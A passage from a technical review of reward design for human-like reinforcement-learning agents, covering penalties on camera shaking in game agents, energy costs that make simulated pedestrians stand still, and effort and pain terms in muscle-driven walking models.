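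If they are right, the floor can't solve the problem, since it reduces the penalty only after the score has dropped. The penalty has the same weight throughout the game, although turning around is useful before the agent has found the platform and mostly pointless afterwards. People also look around when they are lost. A weight that varies by state, as in Bohez and colleagues' method, could in principle leave searching unpenalised and penalise spinning once the agent knows the way. The agent would need an observation or a memory that distinguishes the two situations.

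### Does fatigue explain why people don't shake?

Ho and colleagues say that people avoid shaking and spinning because of physical fatigue, but they measured only how often people shook and spun. Their results don't fit this explanation well. On a keyboard, a player can spin by holding down one key but has to alternate between two keys to shake, so if tired fingers were the reason, people should spin more than they shake. Instead, the eight players shook a little and hardly spun at all.

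The shaking isn't too fast for a person either. An agent with an average shaking cost of 3/7 reverses direction between about 320 and 375 times a minute, well below the 600 actions a minute that Ho and colleagues give as the maximum for human players. Few people could keep reversing that fast for an hour, but a game of *Banana Collector* lasts a few minutes at most.

People may have other reasons to keep the view steady. A picture that swings several times a second is hard to read and can cause nausea. People can also move their eyes without turning the character, and they remember roughly what is behind them. Researchers could test the fatigue explanation by checking whether people shake the view less late in a long session or when the controls are stiffer. If people keep the view steady because a swinging picture is hard to read, slowing the display of each turn should affect their behavior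 more than stiffening the controls.

The answer affects where a designer should put the limit. If the problem is fatigue, the penalty should grow with use and fade with rest, but the shaking penalty covers only the last eight actions. If the problem is what players can see, blurring the agent's images during fast turns might work better. The agent could then still see everything it needs in a water maze by looking around slowly.

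### What people notice when they watch

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, showed 60 people at Microsoft ten pairs of videos each of a character running to a target in a 3D game. In six of the pairs, one video showed a human player and the other a trained agent. Participants picked out the human 84 per cent of the time against an agent that received a coarse depth image and 77 per cent of the time against one that received only numbers. But when the two agents appeared side by side, people mostly found the one with the depth image more human-like, so how human an agent looks seems to depend partly on what it is compared with.

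In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) watched the same agents and found three faults: wild camera swings, frequent collisions with walls, and unexpectedly slow movement. They trained a new version of the depth-image agent with a penalty for each. Camera changes above a set threshold reduced the reward, a collision reduced it by 0.05, and covering too little ground in a step reduced it by 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the target. They also let the agent make finer turns, with six angles to each side instead of three. The new version reached the target about as well as the old one.

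New judges picked out the human in a median of 83 per cent of pairs with either of the older agents. The 92 who judged the new agent did so in a median of 50 per cent, no better than guessing. This is better evidence than a count of reversals that penalties can make movement look human, but the researchers changed the reward and the available turns together, so either change could be responsible.

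Judges often cited smoothness, which made up about 40 per cent of their reasons for calling a video human-like and about 49 per cent of their reasons for calling one not human-like. But the judges who guessed badly cited smooth movement as a sign of a machine more often. ABC-RL minimises shaking rather than aiming for the human amount, so its near-zero shaking in DMLab could look too smooth to be human.

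The judges also disagreed about whether "human-like" meant like a person playing a game or like a person moving in the real world. One objected that nobody would jump down so far in real life without being badly hurt. Another thought that a brief bump into a wall looked human because players get distracted. Of the 53 answers Milani and colleagues examined, 11 clearly referred to a person playing a game, 2 referred to a person moving in the real world, and 40 could have meant either. The designer of a fatigue penalty must also choose between the two, because the player's fingers and the character's legs tire at very different rates.

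### Learning from recordings of people

Hand-written penalties cover only faults that someone has noticed. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defends them, arguing that it is often easier to recognise behaviour that isn't human than to define behaviour that is. One of its experiments penalises agents in DMLab for repeating the same loop of states.

Several members of Ho's team have since moved to human data, because rule-based penalties take so much work to design. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compress short sequences of actions from human demonstrations into a fixed list of typical ones. The agent chooses an entry, and the network turns it into several actions suited to the current situation. The agent still learns from the task reward, but it is unlikely to be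 able to shake rapidly if nobody did so in the demonstrations. They tested this with 25 demonstrations per task, not on games but on a simulated hand opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball.

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) develops the method further. In a test with 22 people, participants mistook the best new agent for a human in 43 per cent of trials, compared with 37 per cent for the earlier version, 25 per cent for the same learning method without human action sequences, and 24 per cent for an agent that only copied the demonstrations. The clips came from each agent's five best attempts out of 25, chosen partly for how human they looked, so the agents' typical movement would probably fool people less often.

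*Stack more levels* (2026) compares Mario agents with 95 human recordings that the researchers had kept out of training. Agents that learned from rewards for running, killing enemies or collecting coins almost never chose the exact action the human chose. Those rewards were meant to create playing styles, not human limits, so the result is weak evidence about penalties like Ho's. Exact agreement is also a harsh measure, since two people would often press different keys at the same moment.

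The researchers then trained agents by imitation, rewarding actions that a classifier finds hard to distinguish from human ones. Devlin and colleagues had warned against using a fixed classifier as a reward, because agents can learn to exploit it. Here the classifier keeps training alongside the agent, which makes it harder to exploit. Imitation alone brought the overall mix of actions closest to the human mix, but the runner, the killer and the collector became hard to tell apart, because the human recordings weren't clearly separated by style. When the researchers added imitation to the reward-trained agents instead, the agents kept more of the three styles but matched human play less closely.

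## Simulated pedestrians: when saving energy means standing still

Film-makers, game designers and people who plan stadium evacuations use simulated crowds, in which each figure has to reach its own destination without bumping into the others. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) lists five reward terms that earlier projects had used: a bonus for arriving, a reward for getting closer, and penalties for collisions, for an uncomfortable speed and for each time step. The weights on these terms were largely arbitrary.

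Penalising energy use might avoid most of that guesswork. People tend to walk at about 1.3 metres per second, close to the speed that uses the least energy per metre, and some evidence suggests that they also choose low-energy paths around one another. If a designer subtracted from the reward the energy a person would use, calculated with constants for a typical human, sensible walking might follow without the other terms.

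### The speed that uses least energy

Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a standard formula for the energy a person uses per second, per kilogram of body mass:

$$E = e_s + e_w v^2$$

Here $v$ is speed in metres per second, $e_s = 2.23$ is the resting cost, which applies even when the person stands still, and $e_w = 1.26$ sets how fast the cost rises with speed. Dividing by speed gives the energy per metre:

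$$\frac{E}{v} = \frac{e_s}{v} + e_w v$$

The first part falls with speed, because a faster walker spends less time on each metre, while the second part rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{e_s}{v^2} + e_w = 0, \qquad v^* = \sqrt{\frac{e_s}{e_w}} = 1.33 \text{ metres per second}$$

At this speed the two parts are equal, so walking uses exactly twice as much energy per second as standing. Each metre takes 3.35 joules per kilogram. The minimum is shallow, with energy use per metre only 4 per cent higher at 1 metre per second and 8 per cent higher at 2 metres per second.

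All of this assumes that the person is going somewhere. Per second, the cheapest speed is zero.

### How discounting favours standing still

Suppose the reward is minus the energy used, and this penalty stops when the agent arrives. If one unit is the energy a standing agent uses in one step, the penalty for standing is 1 per step forever. The penalty for walking at 1.33 metres per second is 2 per step until the agent arrives, after $n$ steps. Compared with standing, walking adds 1 to the penalty at each of the first $n$ steps and reduces it by 1 at every later step.

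Without discounting, the endless saving always wins. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the two sides are

$$\text{extra cost} = \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{saving} = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

Walking is better only if $\gamma^n$ is more than one half, which means

$$n < \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/\gamma)} \approx 69 \quad\text{at } \gamma = 0.99.$$

The agents in the 2022 study make 12 decisions a second, so 69 steps take them 5.7 seconds and cover 7.6 metres. If the goal is further away than that, an agent gets more reward by standing still forever than by walking there at the ideal human speed. The distance also depends on the discount factor and the decision rate, which have nothing to do with people. It would be 77 metres at a discount factor of 0.999, and 1.5 metres at 0.99 with 60 decisions a second.

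This calculation leaves out slower walking and assumes that an episode can last forever. Kwiatkowski and colleagues analysed a case with a time limit, in which an agent walks straight towards a goal 8 metres away at a constant speed and has at most 200 steps. They found that with a discount factor of 0.99, standing still was the best choice of all. The total costs for that distance, in the same units, come out as follows:

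| Behaviour | No discounting, 200-step limit | Discount 0.99, no limit | Discount 0.99, 200-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at 1.33 m/s | 144 | 103 | 103 |
| Walk at 0.77 m/s | 166 | 95 | 95 |
| Stand still | 200 | 100 | 87 |

The last column matches their result. The time limit reduces the total penalty for standing, because the standing agent also stops accumulating penalties after 200 steps, and the break-even point for walking at the ideal speed drops from 69 steps to 56.

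The middle column is less extreme. Without a time limit, an agent 8 metres away shouldn't walk at 1.33 metres per second, but walking at 0.77 is slightly better than standing still. If it can also change speed, the best plan is to set off at about 0.37 metres per second and speed up as it nears the goal. Standing still is better than every way of walking only beyond about 11 metres. So as the distance grows, discounting first makes the agent too slow and then stops it from setting off.

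### How a time limit favours standing still

A time limit causes trouble even without discounting. An agent that won't arrive in time is penalised at every step of the episode, and moving only increases the penalty. In the 8-metre example, an agent has to average 0.48 metres per second to arrive within 200 steps. Standing still for the whole episode gives a total penalty of 200. The total rises with speed to 226 at 0.48 metres per second, then falls, dropping below 200 above about 0.57 and eventually reaching its minimum of 144.

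Early in training, the easiest way for an agent to improve its score is to slow down. An untrained agent is likely to head in the wrong direction, and if it wanders at 1.33 metres per second for the whole episode, it incurs a penalty of 400, twice as much as if it had never moved. Training changes the policy in small steps, so an agent that has slowed almost to a halt gets a better score by slowing further, even though walking properly would score better still.

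For standing still not to be the best policy outright, the time limit has to be long enough. Without discounting, walking a distance $d$ at the ideal speed costs $2e_s\,d/v^*$, and standing until the limit $T$ costs $e_s T$, so walking is better only if

$$T > \frac{2d}{v^*}.$$

The agent therefore needs at least twice as long as the walk takes. For the 20-metre corridor in the 2022 experiments, that minimum is 30 seconds.

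Those experiments mostly used the conventional reward and measured energy separately, but the time limit distorted the energy measurements too. In one scenario, 50 agents had to cross where two corridors met. When the researchers raised the collision penalty to 20, fewer agents reached their goals because most of them stayed where they were. These agents also used the least energy of any tested in that comparison. In other runs, one group walked efficiently to its destination while the other never moved, so energy use was again very low, with a success rate of 50 per cent. Comparing crowds by energy use therefore means little without also reporting how many agents arrived.

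### Giving the agent a reason to arrive

The energy formula can be accurate for people and still lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. People walking at 1.33 metres per second already have somewhere to go. If they stand still instead, they keep using energy and may also miss a train. The agent faces no such consequence, and its energy penalty stops when the episode ends. A discount factor of 0.99 also gives energy used six seconds from now only about half the weight of energy used immediately.

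Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggested removing discounting or changing its form, lengthening the time limit, or changing the reward gradually during training. Removing discounting makes walking the best policy in the 8-metre example, but training can still get stuck because the penalty still rises between standing and walking.

In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the same four researchers then tested reward functions across a range of crowd scenarios and judged them by energy efficiency. They concluded that minimising energy directly is viable if the reward also includes a suitably scaled term that guides the agent to its goal.

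The energy formula indicates what a suitable scale would be. Suppose the agent earns 3.35 for every metre of progress, which is exactly the energy it needs per metre at the ideal speed. If it walks straight towards the goal, its reward per second is

$$3.35\,v - 2.23 - 1.26\,v^2 = -1.26\,(v - 1.33)^2.$$

At 1.33 metres per second, the reward for progress cancels the energy penalty at every step, so the total reward is zero. Every other speed gives a negative reward, and standing still loses 2.23 per second. The agent no longer has to accept a penalty now for a reward that comes later, so neither discounting nor a time limit encourages it to stand still.

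If the reward for progress is too small, the agent moves very slowly. When the goal is distant and rewards are discounted, the best speed is roughly the reward per metre divided by 2.52, so a reward of 1 gives about 0.4 metres per second and a reward of 5 gives about 2 metres per second.

The progress reward must not take the form that Ng and colleagues proved leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With a potential equal to minus the distance, an agent standing 8 metres from its goal would collect 0.08 at every step, for a discounted total of 8. An agent that walks to the goal also collects 8, so standing would remain the better choice wherever it was before. A plain reward for progress favours walking because it gives the standing agent nothing.

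The right-hand side of the equation above is also one of the five conventional terms, the penalty for straying from a preferred speed, with the difference squared. This probably explains why Kwiatkowski and colleagues found in 2022 that, between 1 and 2 metres per second, an exponent of 1.92 made the conventional reward follow the energy curve most closely. When they trained agents, an exponent above 1 could reduce energy use, though the best value depended on the scenario. A speed penalty can't replace the progress reward, because an agent that walks in circles at 1.33 metres per second never incurs the penalty.

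Under the conventional reward, discounting tends to make the agent move faster, the opposite of its effect when the reward counts only energy. Most of the conventional reward comes from reaching the goal, and discounting makes it worth more the sooner the agent arrives. With a squared speed penalty and a discount factor of 0.99, the best speed rose to 1.39 metres per second. With an exponent of 1, it stayed at 1.33 unless the penalty's weight fell below about 0.09, when it jumped to the maximum of 2.

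### Effort in newer pedestrian models

Newer models combine the effort penalty with other reward terms that give the pedestrian a reason to move. In *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a simulator for testing robots among people, the task reward depends on energy use, how closely the pedestrian follows a set path, and whether it faces the right way. An agent that stands still to save energy falls behind on the path and loses reward for following it.

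In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) trained a simulated pedestrian and driver together and compared their behaviour with 34 recorded encounters at a zebra crossing in Leeds. The pedestrian receives $40 - 0.5t$ for arriving at time $t$, plus 1 for each metre of progress, and loses 40 in a collision. The effort penalty models the leg as a pendulum that loses some speed at each footstep, and depends on the work needed to reach the next speed. Standing still incurs no effort penalty, so the incentive to start walking comes from the reward for arriving.

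Without the effort penalty, the simulated pedestrians walked much too fast and always crossed before the car. The two versions without the penalty scored 0.83 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 means simulated and real walking speeds have the same distribution and 1 means they don't overlap. With the penalty, the simulated pedestrians slowed down before the crossing and sped up afterwards, as the real pedestrians did. The average error in the road users' final positions was 11.8 metres with no human limits, 9.4 with limits on movement, and 5.4 with limits on both movement and vision.

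This is decent evidence that an effort penalty can make simulated people walk more realistically when they also have a reason to arrive. It doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the limits on movement also stopped pedestrians from changing speed mid-step and made the car respond more gradually. The researchers also fitted the penalty's strength to the same 34 encounters they used for the comparison. Even so, pedestrians and drivers in the full model moved more slowly overall than the real ones. The penalty may still have been too strong relative to the reward for arriving, although caution caused by poor vision might have the same effect.

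In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by penalising effort only when the pedestrian runs or steps back, not when it walks or stands still. It walks at 1.2 metres per second and runs at 3. It earns 40 points for crossing and up to 5 more for progress, and loses 120 for a collision and 0.02 for every tenth of a second that passes.

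In 10,000 simulated crossings, this pedestrian reached the other side 82.3 per cent of the time and was hit by a vehicle 7.5 per cent of the time. In the remaining 10.2 per cent, it was still trying to cross or waiting when the 60-second limit ran out. The risk of a collision is a better explanation for the waiting than saving energy, since walking carries no greater penalty than standing. If the smaller terms in the reward are ignored, crossing is worthwhile only when the chance of being hit is below one in four. The odds of not crossing rose about fifteenfold with each step up through the study's three levels of traffic density.

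Discounting may still have made the pedestrian wait too long. It loses 12 points for waiting a full minute without discounting, but only about 2 if the discount factor of 0.99 applies at every tenth of a second. The researchers have left training runs that remove individual reward terms for future work, so they can't yet say how much the time penalty or the running penalty contributes to the pedestrian's behaviour.

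## Walking with simulated muscles

An energy formula can give a simulated pedestrian a sensible speed, but it does not specify how the legs should move. Researchers who want the gait to look human often simulate the muscles. In a *musculoskeletal model*, muscles and tendons pull on a skeleton, and the policy sets how strongly each muscle is excited instead of setting a torque for each joint. The simulated physics then imposes several human limits without a penalty.

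### What a muscle can do

Jiang, Van Wouwe and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Biologically Realistic Human Motion Using Joint Torque Actuation*, use a common formula, the Hill-type model, for the force of one muscle:

$$f = f_0\,\big(a\, f_L(l)\, f_V(\dot l) + f_P(l)\big)\cos\alpha$$

Here $f_0$ is the muscle's maximum force and $a$ is its activation, between 0 and 1. $f_L$ is highest when the muscle's length $l$ is intermediate, and $f_V$ falls as the muscle shortens faster. $f_P$ is the springlike pull of a stretched muscle, and $\alpha$ is the angle between its fibres and the tendon. The torque at a joint is the sum of the muscle forces, each multiplied by its lever arm.

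Activation can't be negative, so a muscle can only pull, and a second muscle has to move the joint back. A muscle's strength depends on posture and speed. Because many muscles cross two joints, bending the knee also changes how hard the ankle can push. More detailed models add a delay between the policy's command, called excitation, and activation. Activation takes roughly 10 milliseconds to build up and 40 to die away, so a command that flips every few milliseconds produces a nearly steady pull. This removes much of the jitter that designers would otherwise have to penalise.

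The formula doesn't include fatigue, though, so a fully active muscle pulls as hard after an hour as in the first second. Muscles also make learning harder. In *Lambda-Hold Control*, Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026) work with a body that has 90 muscles for 15 directions of joint movement. They point out that if training adds random noise to each muscle separately, the effects largely cancel and the body hardly moves.

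### Human strength in a body with motors

Jiang and colleagues wanted to impose the limits of muscles without the computation needed to simulate them. They trained two neural networks on data from a muscle model. The first takes a leg's joint angles, joint speeds and proposed torques, and returns the smallest correction that makes the torques possible for human muscles. The second estimates the least effort with which muscles could produce a given set of torques, where effort is the sum of activations weighted by each muscle's maximum force. In reinforcement learning, the simulator applies the corrected torques, and the reward includes the estimated effort. This separation makes it possible to see what the strength limit and the effort term each contribute.

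A jump shows the effect of the strength limit alone. The researchers computed the highest jump for a two-dimensional figure, with no penalty for effort. Its centre of mass reached 1.6 metres with a constant limit of 200 newton metres at each joint, 1.26 metres with the learned limits, and 1.27 metres with full simulated muscles. The figure with constant limits folded its knees and ankles very deeply to get a longer push. In one such pose, its knee torque was 163 newton metres, where human muscles could have produced about 102. An effort penalty is a poor way to prevent this, because it also discourages strong pushes that people can make.

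Walking needs only part of a person's strength, so a strength limit rules out fewer strange gaits. When Jiang and colleagues trained walking policies without recorded motion, constant limits led to rapid ankle movements and a twisting trunk. The learned limits kept the torques within human ability, and adding the learned energy penalty produced longer, less frequent steps and less twisting. Even then, the body hopped when the weight on effort was low and never learned to walk when it was too high. When trained to run, the body hopped at every weight under constant limits. Under the learned limits it ran, and the choice of energy penalty made almost no visible difference. Strength limits seem to matter most near full effort, and energy penalties when the body has strength to spare.

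A round of training took 30 seconds with this method, compared with 7.5 minutes with full muscles. But the method leaves out the delay in muscle activation, so the learned limits allow a torque to reverse instantly. It also assumes that people always use the least effort for a given torque, which excludes tensing opposing muscles to stiffen a joint.

### Speed minus effort minus pain

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained policies to control the muscles directly. They built on DEP-RL, an earlier method that explores by exciting muscles that have lengthened, so that muscles with similar functions tend to act together. DEP-RL had produced robust movement, but with heavily bent joints and opposing muscles working against each other. The 2023 study changed the reward to

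$$r = r_{\text{vel}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}.$$

The velocity term depends on the speed $v$ of the centre of mass, in metres per second:

$$r_{\text{vel}} = \begin{cases} e^{-(v-1.2)^2} & \text{if } v < 1.2\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Standing still earns 0.24 per time step, walking at 1 metre per second earns 0.96, and any speed from 1.2 upwards earns 1. The target of 1.2 metres per second is close to the speed at which people use the least energy per metre walked. Schumacher and colleagues made the reward flat above it so that training could reduce the penalties more easily. Once a policy walks fast enough, it can improve its total only by using less effort or causing less pain. If the reward fell above 1.2, the policy would also have to suppress the small changes of speed within each walking step. The effort penalty already discourages running.

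Effort has three parts:

$$c_{\text{effort}} = \alpha\,a^3 + k_1\,(\Delta u)^2 + k_2\,n$$

The first term penalises activation $a$, with a weight $\alpha$ that changes during training. Cubing the activation favours spreading the work across muscles more strongly than squaring does. The second term penalises $\Delta u$, the change in excitation since the previous step, and the third penalises $n$, the number of muscles above 15 per cent activation.

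The effort cost creates a new problem. A policy can bend the knee backwards until the joint reaches its limit, then rest the body's weight on the straight leg with very little muscle activity. The pain term discourages this:

$$c_{\text{pain}} = k_3\sum_i T_i + k_4\sum_j F_j$$

Here $T_i$ is the torque with which joint $i$ presses against its limit. $F_j$ is the vertical force on foot $j$, which counts only when it exceeds 1.2 times body weight. Both terms are close to zero in a normal walk, so they rule out some harmful gaits without favouring one comfortable gait over another.

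### Raising the price of effort

An effort weight strong enough to produce an economical walk made learning collapse when the researchers applied it from the start. They therefore start $\alpha$ at zero and adjust it after each episode:

1. The program updates a running average of the task return, which measures how well the body walks.
2. If the average is below a threshold, the program lowers $\alpha$ by a small step.
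3. If the average has only recently risen above the threshold, the program leaves $\alpha$ alone and makes the step 10 per cent smaller.
4. If the average has stayed above the threshold for some time, the program raises $\alpha$ by the step.

With the published settings, the first four good episodes after a long run of bad ones shrink the step by about a third in total, and the fifth raises the weight. The swings in $\alpha$ therefore get smaller each time the policy loses the ability to walk and regains it. The weight in Ho and colleagues' game agents depended only on recent scores, but this one accumulates and can keep rising as long as the body walks well.

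Because the weight on the effort penalty changes, a penalty stored with an old step would be out of date. Schumacher and colleagues therefore recalculate the penalty with the current weight each time the program reuses a stored step. They also cap every muscle's excitation at half its maximum.

### How human the walk was

The team used the same reward and weights for four bodies. Three were simulated in Hyfydy, a physics engine for biomechanics, and the fourth, MyoLeg, in MuJoCo. For comparison, the team ran a controller built from simulated reflexes on the simplest body. "Match" is the share of the walking cycle in which the average simulated curve lies within one standard deviation of human recordings. The rough ground consisted of ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees, and all the policies had trained only on flat ground.

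| Body and controller | Muscles | Match | Distance on rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, reflexes | 18 | 68% | 2.5 m |
| 2D, trained policy | 18 | 67% | 10.4 m |
| 3D, trained policy | 22 | 73% | 5.6 m |
| 3D, trained policy | 90 | 50% | 10.6 m |
| 3D (MyoLeg), trained policy | 80 | 43% | Not tested |

The robustness is impressive because the policies were not trained on slopes and had no view of the ground. In a separate test, two of the bodies, controlled by running policies, also crossed much of an obstacle course with tiles that tipped underfoot.

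The match figures are best cases, taken from the most human-like moment in training across ten runs. The researchers chose the four fixed weights by comparing gaits with human data, so human recordings influenced what the policies learned even though none were used in the training itself. The measure is also strict, because a natural curve that is slightly shifted can fall outside the human band for much of the cycle.

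The simulated gaits had some obvious faults. The 90-muscle body bent its knees too little. MyoLeg swayed from side to side, and the force of its feet on the ground lacked the two peaks per step seen in human walking. The simpler bodies didn't roll properly over the ankle. MyoLeg's larger faults may come from its physics, since its tendons can't stretch and its foot contact is simpler than in Hyfydy.

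Removing the pain costs made the gait less human than removing any of the other terms the researchers tested. Replacing the effort term with metabolic energy or energy per distance also made the movement less human. The researchers suspect that saving energy isn't enough of an incentive when the learning method is this flexible. For running, they rewarded speed alone instead of using the capped velocity term, and dropped the effort costs and the cap on excitation. The simulated bodies often crossed their legs and knocked them together to hop, so the researchers had to add a penalty for self-collision.

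### Energy per second, then energy per metre

Kim and Lee (2024), in *Learning Human-like Locomotion Based on Biological Actuation and Rewards*, reached a different view of metabolic energy. They trained a 75 kg body with 120 muscles, also without recorded motion. Their reward covers energy, speed, an upright trunk, a level pelvis, a straight path and not falling.

At first, the reward includes the energy the muscles use per second, relative to body weight, at every step. This gives the policy frequent information about wasteful movements. But a resting body uses less energy per second than a walking one, as the simulated pedestrians showed. Once learning levels off, Kim and Lee switch to energy per metre, calculated once at the end of the episode. Covering more distance for the same energy then improves the score, although this single figure doesn't show which muscle commands were wasteful.

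They report these outcomes:

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Energy per second, then per metre | Stable walking |
| Energy per second only | Four or five steps |
| Energy per metre only | Falls without learning to move forward |
| No energy term | Falls immediately |
| Squared activation instead of metabolic energy | Fails to move forward properly |
| Both feet on the ground at the start | Jumps with both feet |

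The last result helps explain why the successful setting starts each episode with one leg raised. Schumacher and colleagues also started episodes this way. Without that start, random exploration finds jumping more easily than stepping.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether effort should count from the beginning. Schumacher and colleagues ruled out a strong cost, while Kim and Lee made their energy term about as large as the other terms. Kim and Lee also lacked DEP-RL's coordinated exploration, so an early energy term may have been the only thing encouraging calmer, coordinated movement. They show the gaits as sequences of images but don't measure how closely they match human walking, and the successful policy still landed toe first and didn't swing its arms. Their study shows that a metabolic cost can help a body learn to walk, but gives little evidence that it produces a more human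 gait than other costs do.

### Three kinds of effort

"Energy" can mean quite different things in these rewards. *Mechanical work* is the energy that joints transfer by moving. In a simulator, researchers often calculate it as joint torque times joint speed, ignoring the sign, and add it up over time:

$$W = \sum_i\int |\tau_i\,\dot q_i|\,dt$$

*Squared activation* is the sum of $a_i^2$ over the muscles and measures how hard each is working relative to its own maximum. *Metabolic energy* is the chemical energy the muscles use. Formulas estimate it from activation, muscle size and fibre speed, but Jiang and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on one formula.

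| Situation | Mechanical work | Squared activation | Metabolic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a squat | None | High | High |
| Tense opposing muscles at a still joint | None | High | High |
| Activate a large muscle instead of a small one, equally | Depends on movement | Same | Higher |
| Rest on a knee locked at its limit | None | Very low | Little above rest |

All three measures favour the locked knee, so changing the measure of effort can't replace the pain term.

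Ayyıldız and Polat (2026), in *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait*, show how much the choice can matter. Their body has motors instead of muscles. They trained it to swing each arm with the opposite leg, as people do, or with the leg on the same side, or to walk with its arms locked. For people, they cite experiments by Collins and colleagues in which locked arms raised the metabolic energy of walking by about 12 per cent and same-side swinging raised it by up to 26 per cent. The simulator measures only mechanical power and torque. Relative to normal arm swing, the costs changed as follows:

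| Measure | Same-side swing | Locked arms |
|---|---|---|
| Human metabolic energy | up to +26% | +12% |
| Power per unit of speed, flat ground | +2% | −2% |
| Torque per unit of speed, flat ground | −10% | −7% |
| Power per unit of speed, rough ground | +15% | +2% |
| Torque per unit of speed, rough ground | −7% | −8% |

Normal arm swing requires the most torque of the three arm conditions and, on flat ground, the second most power. Ayyıldız and Polat say that the directions of the differences agree with the human experiments, but only the power result for same-side swinging does so on both surfaces. They rightly warn against concluding that locking the arms reduces effort, because the body with locked arms walked at only 1.0 metre per second, compared with 1.5 with normal swing.

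The difference between mechanical and metabolic energy can't explain the whole gap. The simulated body weighs about 50 kg, judging by its published energy use per distance. According to the pedestrian formula, a person of that mass would use roughly 260 watts in total at the simulated body's normal-swing speed, while the simulated joints delivered and absorbed 842 watts. This walk is very wasteful, and the reward did little to prevent it. With the power term's published weight, 842 watts reduces the reward by 0.42 per step, while speed adds 3.1. The power term's reported range also includes negative values, so a step in which the joints mostly brake apparently increases the reward, even though a person's muscles use energy to brake as well.

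### Copying recorded people

A designer can avoid many of these choices by rewarding the body for following a recording. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) describes three reward terms that studies combine when they train muscle models to walk. An imitation term measures the error between the model's joint angles and a person's, a stability term measures balance, and a task term compares the model's speed with the designer's target.

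For *Contact-Rich and Deformable Foot Modeling for Locomotion Control* (2025), researchers filmed a person walking and fitted 18 points on the muscle model to the matching points on the person. They trained a policy to follow the resulting movement, first on a body with rigid feet and then on one with soft feet.

Imitation requires a recording of the right movement, and that movement must suit the simulated body. The recording supplies details that the designer would otherwise have to put into a formula, such as how the ankle rolls, and it guides the policy at every moment, so the policy doesn't have to discover walking. But a recording of healthy walking doesn't show how the same person would walk with a weak calf. It also doesn't show what the muscles do, because relaxed and tense muscles can produce the same joint angles. A designer who cares about the muscles therefore still needs an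 effort penalty.

Effort and pain terms depend on the designer knowing what people try to save or avoid. If the designer is right, the same reward can produce a new gait when the body or the ground changes. In 2025, *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* still described natural walking without motion capture as an open challenge.

### Building in the reflexes

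Two studies from 2026 get more human-like movement by changing what the policy controls. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the 2023 reward but uses a fixed set of simulated reflexes to control the 18 muscles of a 2D body. The reflexes respond to muscle length, speed and force after a delay. The policy adjusts only four of their settings, which affect leg swing, knee support and ankle push-off.

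On a scale where 100 means the average joint movement stays within the human range, this policy averaged 88 over three walking speeds. A policy that controlled the muscles directly averaged 65, and one trained with DEP-RL averaged 48. For the force on the ground, the scores were 85, 28 and 13, so a gait can look fairly human while its feet hit the floor unnaturally. The walking comparison doesn't include the reflexes without the policy, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning.

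Lee and colleagues removed the effort and pain terms. Their policy sets a threshold length for each of 90 muscles, and a stretch reflex activates any muscle that is longer than its threshold. The policy changes the thresholds only about eight times per running cycle. It was rewarded for forward speed, with the reward reduced when the body drifted sideways, and learned to sprint at up to 4.7 metres per second with a regular, alternating gait. The timing of its muscle activity agreed moderately with recordings from people (average correlation 0.42). The timing was close for the calf muscles but wrong for the muscle at the front of the shin.

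In the same test, DEP-RL produced an awkward fast walk at 2.6 metres per second. Schumacher and colleagues reached 6.5 metres per second with DEP-RL on the same type of body, but with a different reward and adjusted muscle forces, so the gap may be largely due to the set-up. Lee and colleagues chose sprinting because its aim is uncontroversial, while any reward for walking includes a debatable assumption about what people try to minimise. Their result fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that the energy term hardly affects running, but it doesn't show that simulated walking can work without an energy term.

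### Letting a language model write the reward

In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models*, Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues automate the search for reward terms with a system called MoVLR. It starts from a description such as "walk forward with upright posture". A language model writes the reward as code, and MoVLR trains a policy on it and makes a video of the result. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, compares the video with the description and lists faults in the movement. The language model then changes the terms or their weights, and the cycle repeats.

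The team tested the system on eight tasks, including walking on slopes, walking with weakened leg muscles, and pouring from a bottle. On flat, sloped and rough ground, its policies walked further than those from other methods that use language models to write rewards. Soedarmadji and colleagues (2025) conclude that MoVLR consistently outperforms human-designed rewards too, but on their project page its result for a simulated ostrich is slightly lower than that of the human-designed reward.

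Distance walked is a weak test of human-like walking, since the 2023 policies could cross rough ground while matching human gait poorly. Video is also limited as a test, because a vision-language model may detect a knee that bends backwards but can't detect opposing muscles contracting against each other in a leg that looks relaxed. To detect this, the system would also have to give the model the muscle activations or an estimate of metabolic energy.

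## Reaching and grasping

Reaching for a cup takes far less energy than walking, so it is less obvious that saving effort should shape the movement. People nevertheless reach in very similar ways. The hand follows a nearly straight path, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. In a fast reach, one muscle starts the arm moving, the opposing muscle brakes it, and the first muscle then fires again as the hand settles on the target. People also slow down for small targets. *Fitts's law* states that the time a reach takes rises in a straight line with its index of difficulty,

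$$\text{ID} = \log_2\left(\frac{D}{W}+1\right),$$

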